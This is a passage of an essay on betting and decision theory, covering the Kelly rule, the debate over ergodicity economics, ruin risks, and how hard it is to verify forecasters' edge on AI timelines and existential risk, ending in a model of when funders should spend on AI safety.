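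Browne's *Can You Do Better Than Kelly in the Short Run?* (2000) compares the Kelly rule with the strategy that gives the best chance of reaching a target by a fixed deadline. Suppose the bettor who wins 53% of the time has $100 and needs $200. With one round left, she should stake everything, which gives her a 53% chance, while the Kelly stake of $6 would give her none. With three rounds left, she can raise her chance to 54.5% by staking half her money first. With thousands of rounds left, she will almost certainly reach $200 with small stakes.

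### Betting with money meant for others

Suppose a donor can make a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning. She should stake all her money if every dollar she gives does the same amount of good, but only 2% of it if the good grows with the logarithm of the amount she gives.

A small donor's best stake depends on how much money the whole cause has. If a cause has $100 million and the good it does grows with the logarithm of that total, the best stake for the cause as a whole is $2 million. A donor with $10,000 to give is so far below this that she should stake all of it, because winning or losing $10,000 barely changes what each dollar is worth to the cause.

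A funder who provides half the money for the same cause should also stake $2 million, which is only 4% of its $50 million. Small donors are in a similar position if they all bet on the same event. If together they stake half of the cause's money on one toss, this is as bad for the cause as losing about 12% of its funds for certain, even though the bet has a positive expected value. A donor also doesn't count as small for this purpose if she is the only supporter of a project that would close without her.

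Some stakes are also too large for anyone to be in the position of a small donor. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the only one. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing, if the new Earths were real and didn't affect one another. After ten rounds of double or nothing, the expected number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that any are left is one in 840.

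## What does the ergodicity critique show?

In Bankman-Fried's game, the average number of Earths rises with every round while the chance that any are left falls towards zero. The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists go wrong by relying on averages like this one, because nobody experiences them. He and his collaborators call their alternative ergodicity economics. Its supporters have applied it to investment, and some to the survival of humanity.

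### Averages over people and averages over time

A quantity is ergodic if its average over many people at one moment equals one person's average over a long time. If a thousand people each toss a coin once and win $1 for heads, they average about 50 cents a toss. One person who tosses a coin a thousand times on the same terms also averages about 50 cents a toss, so the winnings per toss are ergodic.

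In Peters's best-known example, the two averages differ. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Her whole wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. The average result of one toss is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

which is a gain of 5%. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In a long series, heads and tails come up about equally often, so she loses about 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

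If many players start with $100 each, after two rounds a quarter have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36. The average is $110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, the median player has 52 cents, and only about 14% of players are ahead. As in Ziemba's simulations, a few very lucky players pull the average up.

Thorp's 53% bettor also has an average gain higher than her typical growth, but both are positive. In Peters's gamble, the average gain is positive and the typical growth is negative because the player stakes everything on every toss.

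Suppose she stakes a quarter of her wealth each time and keeps the rest in cash. Heads then multiplies her total wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. One head and one tail together multiply it by 1.0125, so her wealth grows by about 0.6% a round in the long run. A quarter is the Kelly stake for this gamble. If she stakes half, her wealth neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, and if she stakes more than half, it shrinks.

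The gamble is therefore worth taking if the stake is the right size. Someone facing an all-or-nothing decision can't choose the stake, although a laboratory can sometimes adjust it by launching a model in stages.

### Growth without a utility function

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, accept only two reasons for using an expected value. Either a large group shares its winnings, so that each member receives the average, or the quantity is ergodic, so that the average describes what happens to one person over time. In all other cases, they say, a person should maximise the growth rate of her wealth over time.

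To calculate that growth rate, she has to know whether her winnings add up or compound. The changes in her wealth are ergodic if they add up, and the changes in its logarithm are ergodic if they compound. She should maximise the average of whichever is ergodic, which is also Kelly's advice. Peters and Gell-Mann contribute a different justification. They use the logarithm because of how wealth grows, whatever the person feels about money, and conclude that they "have no need for the concept of utility".

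Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, extend this to other ways in which wealth can change. Each has its own transformation that makes the changes ergodic, as the logarithm does for compounding. Someone whose utility function is that transformation makes the same choices under both theories. Peters and Adamou therefore think economists could predict people's attitudes to risk from their circumstances. A wage earner without savings, whose wealth changes mostly by addition, should be less cautious about a given gamble than someone living off investments.

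### The economists' replies

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory doesn't assume that anyone receives the average. It can guide one person making a single choice, who weighs the possible results by their probabilities because she doesn't know which one will happen. The theorems that support the theory don't involve averages over people or time.

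They also argue that the growth rate can be a bad guide. In their example, someone with $10,000 chooses between two processes that last three rounds.

- Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 in every round. She is certain to end up with a thousandth of a cent.
- Process B multiplies her wealth by ten in each round with a probability of 99.99%. Otherwise it multiplies her wealth by 10^−200,000, which leaves her with practically nothing. She has a 99.97% chance of ending up with $10 million.

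Almost everyone would choose B. But the growth rate is the average logarithm of the multiplier. Using logarithms to base ten, this is −3 per round for A. For B it is

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 ≈ −19.

A person who maximises growth should therefore choose certain poverty over an almost certain fortune.

The example is artificial, and it counts equally against anyone with logarithmic utility. It works because growth rates are a good guide only when a process lasts long enough for its rare disasters to happen, and three rounds are far too few. If process B continued forever, a disaster would happen about once every 10,000 rounds and cancel 200,000 tenfold gains, so B would be the worse choice.

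Doctor and colleagues add that people care about more than their final wealth. They spend money along the way, and they need more of it in some years than in others. Many consequences of an AI launch, such as who ends up holding power, aren't quantities, so they have no growth rate.

Peters and Adamou argue that expected utility is an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will happen. They summarize the objection as "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Their example is a person who values every dollar equally. She accepts the 50%/40% gamble every time and, if she plays for long enough, is almost certain to lose nearly everything.

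Someone who values every dollar equally and keeps taking the gamble will probably end up poor, but she could know this in advance and still think that the tiny chance of a vast fortune makes up for it. Most people would disagree because they don't value every dollar equally, and a utility function can represent that. So the gamble is a good argument against treating an extra dollar as equally valuable at every level of wealth, but it doesn't refute expected utility theory.

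The economist Alexis Akira Toda made the harshest attack. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard problem, which is how much of one's wealth to put into shares. To maximise growth, an investor should hold

(expected return on shares − safe return) / (volatility of shares)².

If shares return five percentage points more than safe assets and have a volatility of 20%, an investor maximises growth by holding 125% of her wealth in shares. A rule that everyone should maximise growth therefore implies that every investor should borrow an amount equal to a quarter of her wealth to buy more shares. Under expected utility with the most common kind of utility function, she should instead divide the 125% by her degree of risk aversion. This is 1 for logarithmic utility, so someone twice as risk-averse should hold only 62.5%.

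Toda then imagines an investor who lives through three periods, youth, middle age and retirement, and must decide how much to spend and invest in each. A graduate student could solve this problem with standard theory, but Toda doubts that anyone could solve it by maximising growth. He concludes that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions to count as science.

That conclusion is too strong, because Toda himself describes the rule for shares as a testable prediction, and experimenters have tested another of the theory's predictions. His more serious complaint is that the theory has little to offer people who earn and spend money over a lifetime.

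### Does the long run remove the uncertainty?

Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. They think any general theory of decisions under uncertainty has to include psychology, because people differ in how they feel about risk. In the same issue of the journal, Peters and ten colleagues say in their *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023) that Ford and Kay wrongly believe the theory applies only after so many rounds that no measurable uncertainty remains. They argue that uncertainty is large where their model operates. Ford and Kay, in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, say that their criticism remains unanswered.

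Staking a quarter of her wealth on each of Peters's tosses makes a player's wealth grow faster in the long run than staking any other fixed fraction. But after one round she has an even chance of having less than if she hadn't played. After 100 rounds the chance is still about 31%, and she needs roughly 870 rounds to be 95% likely to be ahead.

Peters's group is therefore right that a growth-maximiser faces a good deal of uncertainty for a long time. But this also supports Ford and Kay, because a cautious player like Samuelson's Harriet could reasonably prefer a smaller stake during those hundreds of rounds.

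### The Copenhagen experiment

Peters's theory predicts that if people try to make their wealth grow, the same person will be more cautious when gains and losses compound than when they add up. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 people in Copenhagen.

Each participant came in on two days and received 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) each day. They first watched a series of abstract images, each with a fixed effect on their money. On one day the images added or subtracted a sum, and on the other they multiplied the money by a factor. Participants then chose 312 times between two gambles, each an even chance of one of two images. The researchers kept the results hidden, picked ten of the chosen gambles at random at the end of the day, and applied them to the participant's money.

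Meder and colleagues measured caution on a scale where 0 means valuing every krone equally and 1 means logarithmic utility. The values that maximise growth are 0 on the adding day and 1 on the multiplying day. The most likely values for the participants were 0.15 and 1.15, respectively, and every participant was more cautious on the multiplying day.

The evidence from individual choices was more mixed. Valuing every krone equally and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in only 25 of the 312 choices each day. In 72% of these choices on the multiplying day, participants took the gamble that logarithmic utility favoured, as the theory predicts. On the adding day they split almost evenly, although the theory predicts that they would favour the other gamble.

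Doctor and colleagues criticised a preliminary version of the study. Their main objection is that the researchers analysed each choice as if it were the only one and the participant would receive its result. Participants actually received only the final sum, so expected utility theory should apply to that sum. They also raised two problems with the design:

- The researchers kept payouts between fixed limits, so the sums didn't purely add up or multiply.
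- Compounding is harder to understand than addition. People may have been more cautious on the multiplying day simply because they were less sure what they were choosing.

They added that even a perfect refutation of expected utility as a description of behaviour would not be new. Psychologists and economists have known for decades that people violate it, and many economists use other theories to predict what people do.

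Later experiments have given partial answers. *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) found that people were more cautious with compounding bets, but only when they had to decide quickly.

Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), including Peters, ran a larger version in Copenhagen, reported in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*. They registered their methods in advance and analysed the choices of 58 people. Participants made 160 choices per session, saw their balance change after each one, and were paid in proportion to their final balance. All 58 were more cautious when results compounded than when they added up. The best group estimates of risk aversion were about 0.10 for adding and 1.06 for multiplying, close to the predicted 0 and 1. People who were among the most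 cautious in one session also tended to be so in the other, so personality still mattered.

This is good evidence that people adapt to the way a game repeats. It doesn't fully answer Doctor and colleagues, because the analysis still treats each choice separately, even though pay depends on the final amount. The researchers also still intervened when someone's wealth became very high or low, and nobody could lose their own money. Participants made a series of 160 choices, so the experiment doesn't show how people choose when they have only one choice, let alone how they should.

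### What survives when there is only one round?

Peters and Gell-Mann concede that their methods "produce little insight" into gambles that happen only once. They think such gambles are rare because the result of nearly every gamble affects what a person can do next: "If we lose our house, we cannot bet the house again." Their example of a true one-time gamble is a bet by someone who will die right after the coin lands.

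So the growth argument gives no reason to reject expected value for a choice with no later rounds. It also fails when one possible result is the loss of everything. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any gamble with some chance of total loss has a growth rate of minus infinity, however small that chance or large the possible gain. A laboratory that treated extinction as total loss and chose the option with the highest growth rate would refuse a launch at a risk of 1%, 3% or one in a billion. A better forecast wouldn't change its decision unless it put the risk at exactly zero. But humanity could also die out without the launch, so refusing has a growth rate of minus infinity too, and the rule can't rank the two options.

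The critique's warning about ruin is more useful. Ruin is a loss after which no further rounds are possible. If each step in a series has an independent chance *r* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* steps is

(1 − r)^n.

A 1% risk taken 70 times leaves a 49.5% chance of survival, or about even odds.

| Risk of ruin at each step | Chance of surviving 10 steps | 70 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
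| 0.1% | 99% | 93% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 49% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 3% | 0.004% |

A forecasting error of one percentage point can therefore matter a great deal over a series of steps. If the true risk is 2% per step when everyone believes it is 1%, the chance of surviving 70 steps is 24% instead of 49%. A laboratory that keeps releasing more powerful models may be taking repeated risks like these.

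However, the steps may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every step has a 2% risk and a 50% chance that all of them are harmless. The risk of the first step is still 1%, but the chance of surviving 70 steps rises from 49% to 62%. Survival is also evidence that the steps are harmless. After 70 safe steps, the chance that they are harmless rises from 50% to about 80%, and the estimated risk of the next step falls to about 0.4%.

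Ruin can also change a single decision, because someone who is ruined loses everything they could have done later. In the earlier launch example, with a gain of 100 or a loss of 300, the threshold was a 25% risk. Suppose failure would also end the laboratory's later work, worth another 200. The total loss is then 500, and the threshold falls to 100/600, or about 17%. At its estimated risk of 20%, the laboratory should no longer launch. A forecast that would move its estimate to 15% or 25% was worthless before, but is now worth 5 units because the laboratory would launch at 15%. Ordinary expected value gives this result as long as the laboratory counts everything it could lose.

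### Longtermism and the fate of the world

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Many longtermists use expected value to compare projects, and critics point out that this seems to commit them to playing games like Bankman-Fried's. To avoid this, supporters of ergodicity economics on the Effective Altruism Forum have recommended using expected value for one-time choices and for results that add up, and growth over time for risks that repeat and compound.

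One of their examples is a 200-round game in which each round has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world. Expected happiness rises by 80% a round, to about 10^51 times its starting level. But the chance that the world survives all 200 rounds is about one in 1.4 billion. In a simulation of 500 worlds, the last one ended after 59 rounds.

As several people pointed out in reply, expected utility can already justify refusing games like this. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the world's happiness, so each further gain counts for less. A 51% chance of doubling that happiness and a 49% chance of ending the world is then worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for leaving the world alone. Someone who counts all gains equally has no reason to refuse even repeated bets, since by her own values the tiny chance of an enormous gain makes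 up for the likely loss. Telling her that the world will probably end doesn't show that she has reasoned badly, though it may persuade her to change her values.

The proposed division between one-time and repeated choices is also unstable, because we can describe any fixed series of gambles as a single gamble. Two tosses of Peters's coin are the same as one gamble with a 25% chance of gaining 125%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of losing 64%. A person who follows the proposal would refuse the two tosses as a repeated gamble but accept the equivalent single gamble, because its expected gain is about 10%. In the discussion, Kay's co-author Matthew Ford asked what justifies combining growth maximisation with expected value, given that the two are incompatible, and said that he didn't think a good justification exists.

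Supporters have also argued that expected value can't handle extinction, because losing all future people would be an infinite loss. But the loss is finite if there is a constant risk of extinction from other causes and the world's yearly happiness stays the same. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the expected future is worth 1,000 years of present happiness, which is huge but can still be compared with other things. The expected total becomes infinite only if happiness grows at least as fast as the chance of survival shrinks. And if extinction really were an infinite loss, any action that raised its probability at all would be forbidden, which is as extreme as the conclusions the argument was meant to avoid.

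A more practical example is virus hunting, in which laboratories look for or create dangerous viruses so that others can prepare vaccines. Each grant may have a high expected value, but supporters of ergodicity economics warn that a funder who keeps making such grants could raise the risk of extinction, because a virus might escape. If each year adds a 0.1% risk, 70 years add up to about 7%. That is a good reason for funders to add up the risk across all the grants they plan to make. But a funder who counts the loss of the future in each year's expected value has already included this risk. If a grant prevents more extinction risk than it causes, repeating it will too, unless the benefits shrink or the danger grows.

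## Can anyone show that they have an edge in forecasting advanced AI?

The calculations so far have assumed that the forecaster's edge is known. The mayor knew that the hydrologist's measurements would move her probability by five points, and the laboratory knew how much its test could reveal. In practice, a buyer has to judge whether someone who says 53% when everyone else says 50% is better informed. The best evidence is a long record of past forecasts, but forecasters of advanced AI have only short records.

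### How long a record has to be

If a bettor's true chance of winning is *p*, the share of bets she wins over *n* bets typically differs from p by √(p(1 − p)/n). Statisticians call this the standard error, and often treat a result as more than luck if it is at least two standard errors away from what luck would produce. An edge of *d* reaches that mark after about

n = 4p(1 − p) / d²

bets, which at even odds is simply 1/d². A three-point edge therefore needs about 1,100 bets, a one-point edge 10,000 and a ten-point edge 100.

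These figures are on the low side. Over 1,100 bets, the 53% bettor has only an even chance of reaching the mark, because half the time she wins less than 53%. She needs about 3,000 bets for a 90% chance. If 400 people each guessed 1,100 coin tosses, about nine of them would reach the mark by luck.

Transformative AI will arrive at most once. Suppose one forecaster gave it a 53% chance of arriving by some date, another gave it 50%, and it arrives by then. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better forecaster should now give the first a 51.5% chance of being better.

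When forecasters disagree more, a single event can give stronger evidence about which of them is better. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives separate forecasts for the Automated Coder milestone. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by January 2030. If it hasn't arrived by April 2030, Lifland will have given that outcome nearly five times the probability that Kokotajlo did. But that result would come too late for anyone choosing between their forecasts now. The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they can't be scored properly if governments or companies slow it down.

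### What forecasters got right and wrong

The alternative is to score forecasts of smaller steps. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in subjects such as AI and biology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that resolved first.

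Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

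These four events were not independent, because AI progressed faster than expected in general and that affected all of them. If they had been independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If we count them as one surprise and use the average probabilities, 24.6% and 9.7%, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made them less accurate on that topic. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across the 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

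Whether forecasters have an edge also depends on what they are compared with. The average score in a sample of educated members of the public would have ranked at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, yet even the median didn't clearly beat the trend line. The choice of questions favored the algorithms somewhat, since many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, a decision-maker can draw a trend line for free, so a paid forecaster has to do better than that.

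### The 2025 survey

The website AI Digest runs a yearly AI survey whose questions all resolve within a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 2025 round, which had 421 participants. Most had some experience in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
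|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
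| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the technical test results well but were less accurate about AI's effects in the world. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. The revenue figure they started from was out of date, but that explains only part of the error.

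The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high.

Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did.

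Three more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in cybersecurity, in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in autonomy. The median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three ratings went up. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. These results don't show skill, though three questions are far too few to show a lack of it.

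Some well-known forecasters did place near the top. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting competitions, came 14th. These results are encouraging, though a dozen questions are too few to distinguish one person's skill from luck.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide a longer record. The institute announced it in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, and now also surveys superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the eighth round, from June 2026, which was the first to repeat a question from the first round, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The answers show how opinions have changed, but no one will be able to tell who was right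 for many years.

Some of the panel's questions are also hard to interpret. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that its report had presented 23% as the probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked the experts what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, and it corrected the wording. When that question resolves, it will measure how well the experts predicted one another's opinions.

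### AI systems can build a record faster

An AI system can answer hundreds of questions a week, so it could show a small edge much sooner than a person could. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on ForecastBench, its continuing test of AI forecasters, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, scored 0.101. That improvement is about 33 times the 53% forecaster's improvement over someone who always says 50%.

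The institute has since concluded that the best models have probably caught up with superforecasters on this test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the institute's summary of when superforecasters expect AI to beat them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, also casts doubt on papers that claim AI has matched superforecasters. Many of them test models on questions that have already resolved, and information about the answers can leak into a model's training data or search results. Tournaments on open questions avoid this problem. The forecasting site Metaculus compared AI programs with professional forecasters in four successive quarters, from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals scored higher in all four, though in one the margin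 was small enough to be luck.

Metaculus ran another tournament in early 2026, with 173 programs and 297 scored questions. The professionals were still narrowly ahead. By the rule above, 297 questions at even odds are enough to detect an edge of about six points. Confirming a lead of two or three points would take several such tournaments.

Even a clear lead would show only general skill at predicting events a few months away. AI programs' trading results were mostly losses, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting them with even that skill.

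### Does short-run accuracy reveal who is right about the long run?

Researchers have so far found little sign that people who forecast the next year well also have better long-run views. If they did, decision-makers could listen to whoever had scored best.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the tournament on threats to humanity, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants had no distinctive view of the danger from AI.

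Epoch AI compared participants in the 2025 survey by when they expected machines to outperform humans at every task. On the five technical benchmarks, those who expected this by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and those who expected it later scored +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores on the whole survey ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time. Epoch AI doesn't give the size of each group, but half of the 421 participants expected this by 2030, so each group probably had about 200 people.

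This result doesn't prove that the groups are equally good. The gap has a standard error of about 0.085, so the true difference could be several times as large as the measured one, or could favour the other group. More participants would help only a little, because all five benchmarks depend on the same year of AI progress. Even thousands of participants would mainly show which group's forecasts happened to fit 2025.

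Benchmark forecasts might never show whether anyone has an edge in forecasting advanced AI, because people who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about what those scores mean. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that advanced AI is decades away, differ mainly over how well benchmarks measure progress towards it.

Discussion hasn't settled the question either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the tournament's experts nor its superforecasters moved the other group much, despite having four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another. In a smaller study by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 11 people on each side looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The concerned group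 put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

Suppose someone thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the probability that the sceptics were right rises only from 50% to about 56%, because the concerned group also expected no catastrophe. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 167 to 1, but there might be no survivors to learn from it.

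### How far serious forecasts move

Small edges are even harder to see when the forecasts change a lot. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its members' past median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence will arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some of the early dates are reconstructed from less precise statements.

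| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that this kind of AI would arrive before 2028.

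The November change surprised them. It followed METR's finding about Anthropic's rate of progress, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions.

In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which implies roughly 20% by the end of 2027. By November he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, normally a later milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. His probability of the Automated Coder arriving by then must therefore have risen by at least 30 points, ten times a three-point edge.

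A large revision isn't necessarily a mistake. Any forecast ends at 0% or 100%, and good forecasters get there in steps as evidence arrives. If a forecaster starts at 50% and always uses the evidence correctly, the squares of her steps add up to 0.25 on average. That could be about three steps of 30 percentage points or about 280 steps of three points. But upward and downward steps should balance on average, as with the mayor's flood forecast. Lifland's medians moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was updating too slowly.

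Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's report. He thinks many people were only making changes they should have made months before, while others were going too far. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely endorsed METR's findings but then came to doubt them. He argues that part of Anthropic's acceleration may come from running more experiments with more computing power, rather than from AI doing researchers' work. He also doubts Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would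 give up 40% of their team, which implies that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. From this, Tadepalli calculates that AI speeds up overall progress by 10–12%, though he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

So people who know the subject well can read the same report and disagree by far more than three points. Checking past predictions doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% if they averaged the individual predictions instead of the categories. By August their estimate was 70–90%, and in November they found that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

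A forecaster could still have a three-point edge despite all this movement, but a buyer couldn't detect it. Keeping a forecast up to date also matters more than refining it, because a forecast's average value grows with the square of the shift. A justified 30-point revision is therefore worth about 100 times as much as a three-point one.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider three ways to make such an estimate. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents, but there are none for human extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use the laws of physics to predict an asteroid's path,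 but no comparable theory covers AI and the societies that build it. The third is personal judgement, and they think that putting a number on it makes speculation look like measurement.

The sample-size formula supports them on one point. Telling a true risk of 1% from one of 3%, the difference that decided the cautious laboratory's launch, would take about 200 independent cases. Nobody will ever observe 200 cases of possible extinction, so nobody can show an edge of two percentage points on that question.

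In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman 2024), a product manager at Metaculus replies that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. She sees probabilities as a complement to scenarios and qualitative predictions. Tracking works for benchmarks and revenue, but the tournament results so far give no reason to think that it identifies the best judges of extinction risk.

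Aryeh Englander, who studies AI risk, made a different reply in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. He wrote that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. He added that this doesn't show that governments should restrict AI either.

Decisions also imply probabilities, even when nobody states them. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 1% of what the catastrophe would destroy. It is worth buying if the risk is above 2%. A government that weighs costs against expected losses and turns the safeguard down is acting as if the risk were below 2%.

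The implied number is only a limit, though, and some decisions don't need a more precise one. A commenter on a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the probability of doom matters only for particular decisions, so the first step is to work out the threshold for each one. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice fits this approach, since they favour policies that do more good than harm across a range of risk estimates.

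If the safeguard cost only 0.01% of what was at stake, its threshold would be 0.02%, and both the concerned group, at 20%, and the sceptics, at 0.12%, should buy it. When it costs 1%, only the concerned group should buy it, and neither group has a record that a government could use to decide which of them to believe.

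## What should a funder pay for a better forecast of AI timelines?

Funders can't tell from past records whose AI timelines are best, but they still have to decide how fast to spend. Money they give this year can help even if advanced AI arrives in 2028, while money they invest will buy more if AI arrives in 2040. A better forecast of the date is worth paying for if it improves this choice.

### A model of when to spend

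*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money meant for reducing risks from AI and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. The model has four steps.

- Each year the funder spends some money on safety research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.
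- This spending builds up a stock of research and a stock of influence. Each extra dollar in the same year buys less, and influence gets more expensive as other people compete for it.
- The two stocks determine how well prepared the world is. The chance of success if AGI arrives in a given year rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.
- The model multiplies that chance by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, makes a small deduction for other disasters that might come first, and adds up all the years.

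The total is the funder's utility, roughly the overall probability of success, and Cook and Corlouer looked for the spending schedule that maximizes it. Assuming that making AGI safe is moderately difficult, they found that the funder should spend an average of about 30% of its capital a year until 2030 if the median date for AGI is 2030, 12% if it is 2040 and 10% if it is 2050. Real funders were spending at most 3% a year.

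In December 2022, Tristan Cook used the model to calculate how much it would help the funder to learn the right timeline. He found the best schedule for a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and for a medium one, with a median of 2039. He then calculated how well each schedule would do if the other timeline were right.

| Funder's schedule | Utility if the short timeline is right | Utility if the medium timeline is right |
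|---|---|---|
| Best for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for the medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |

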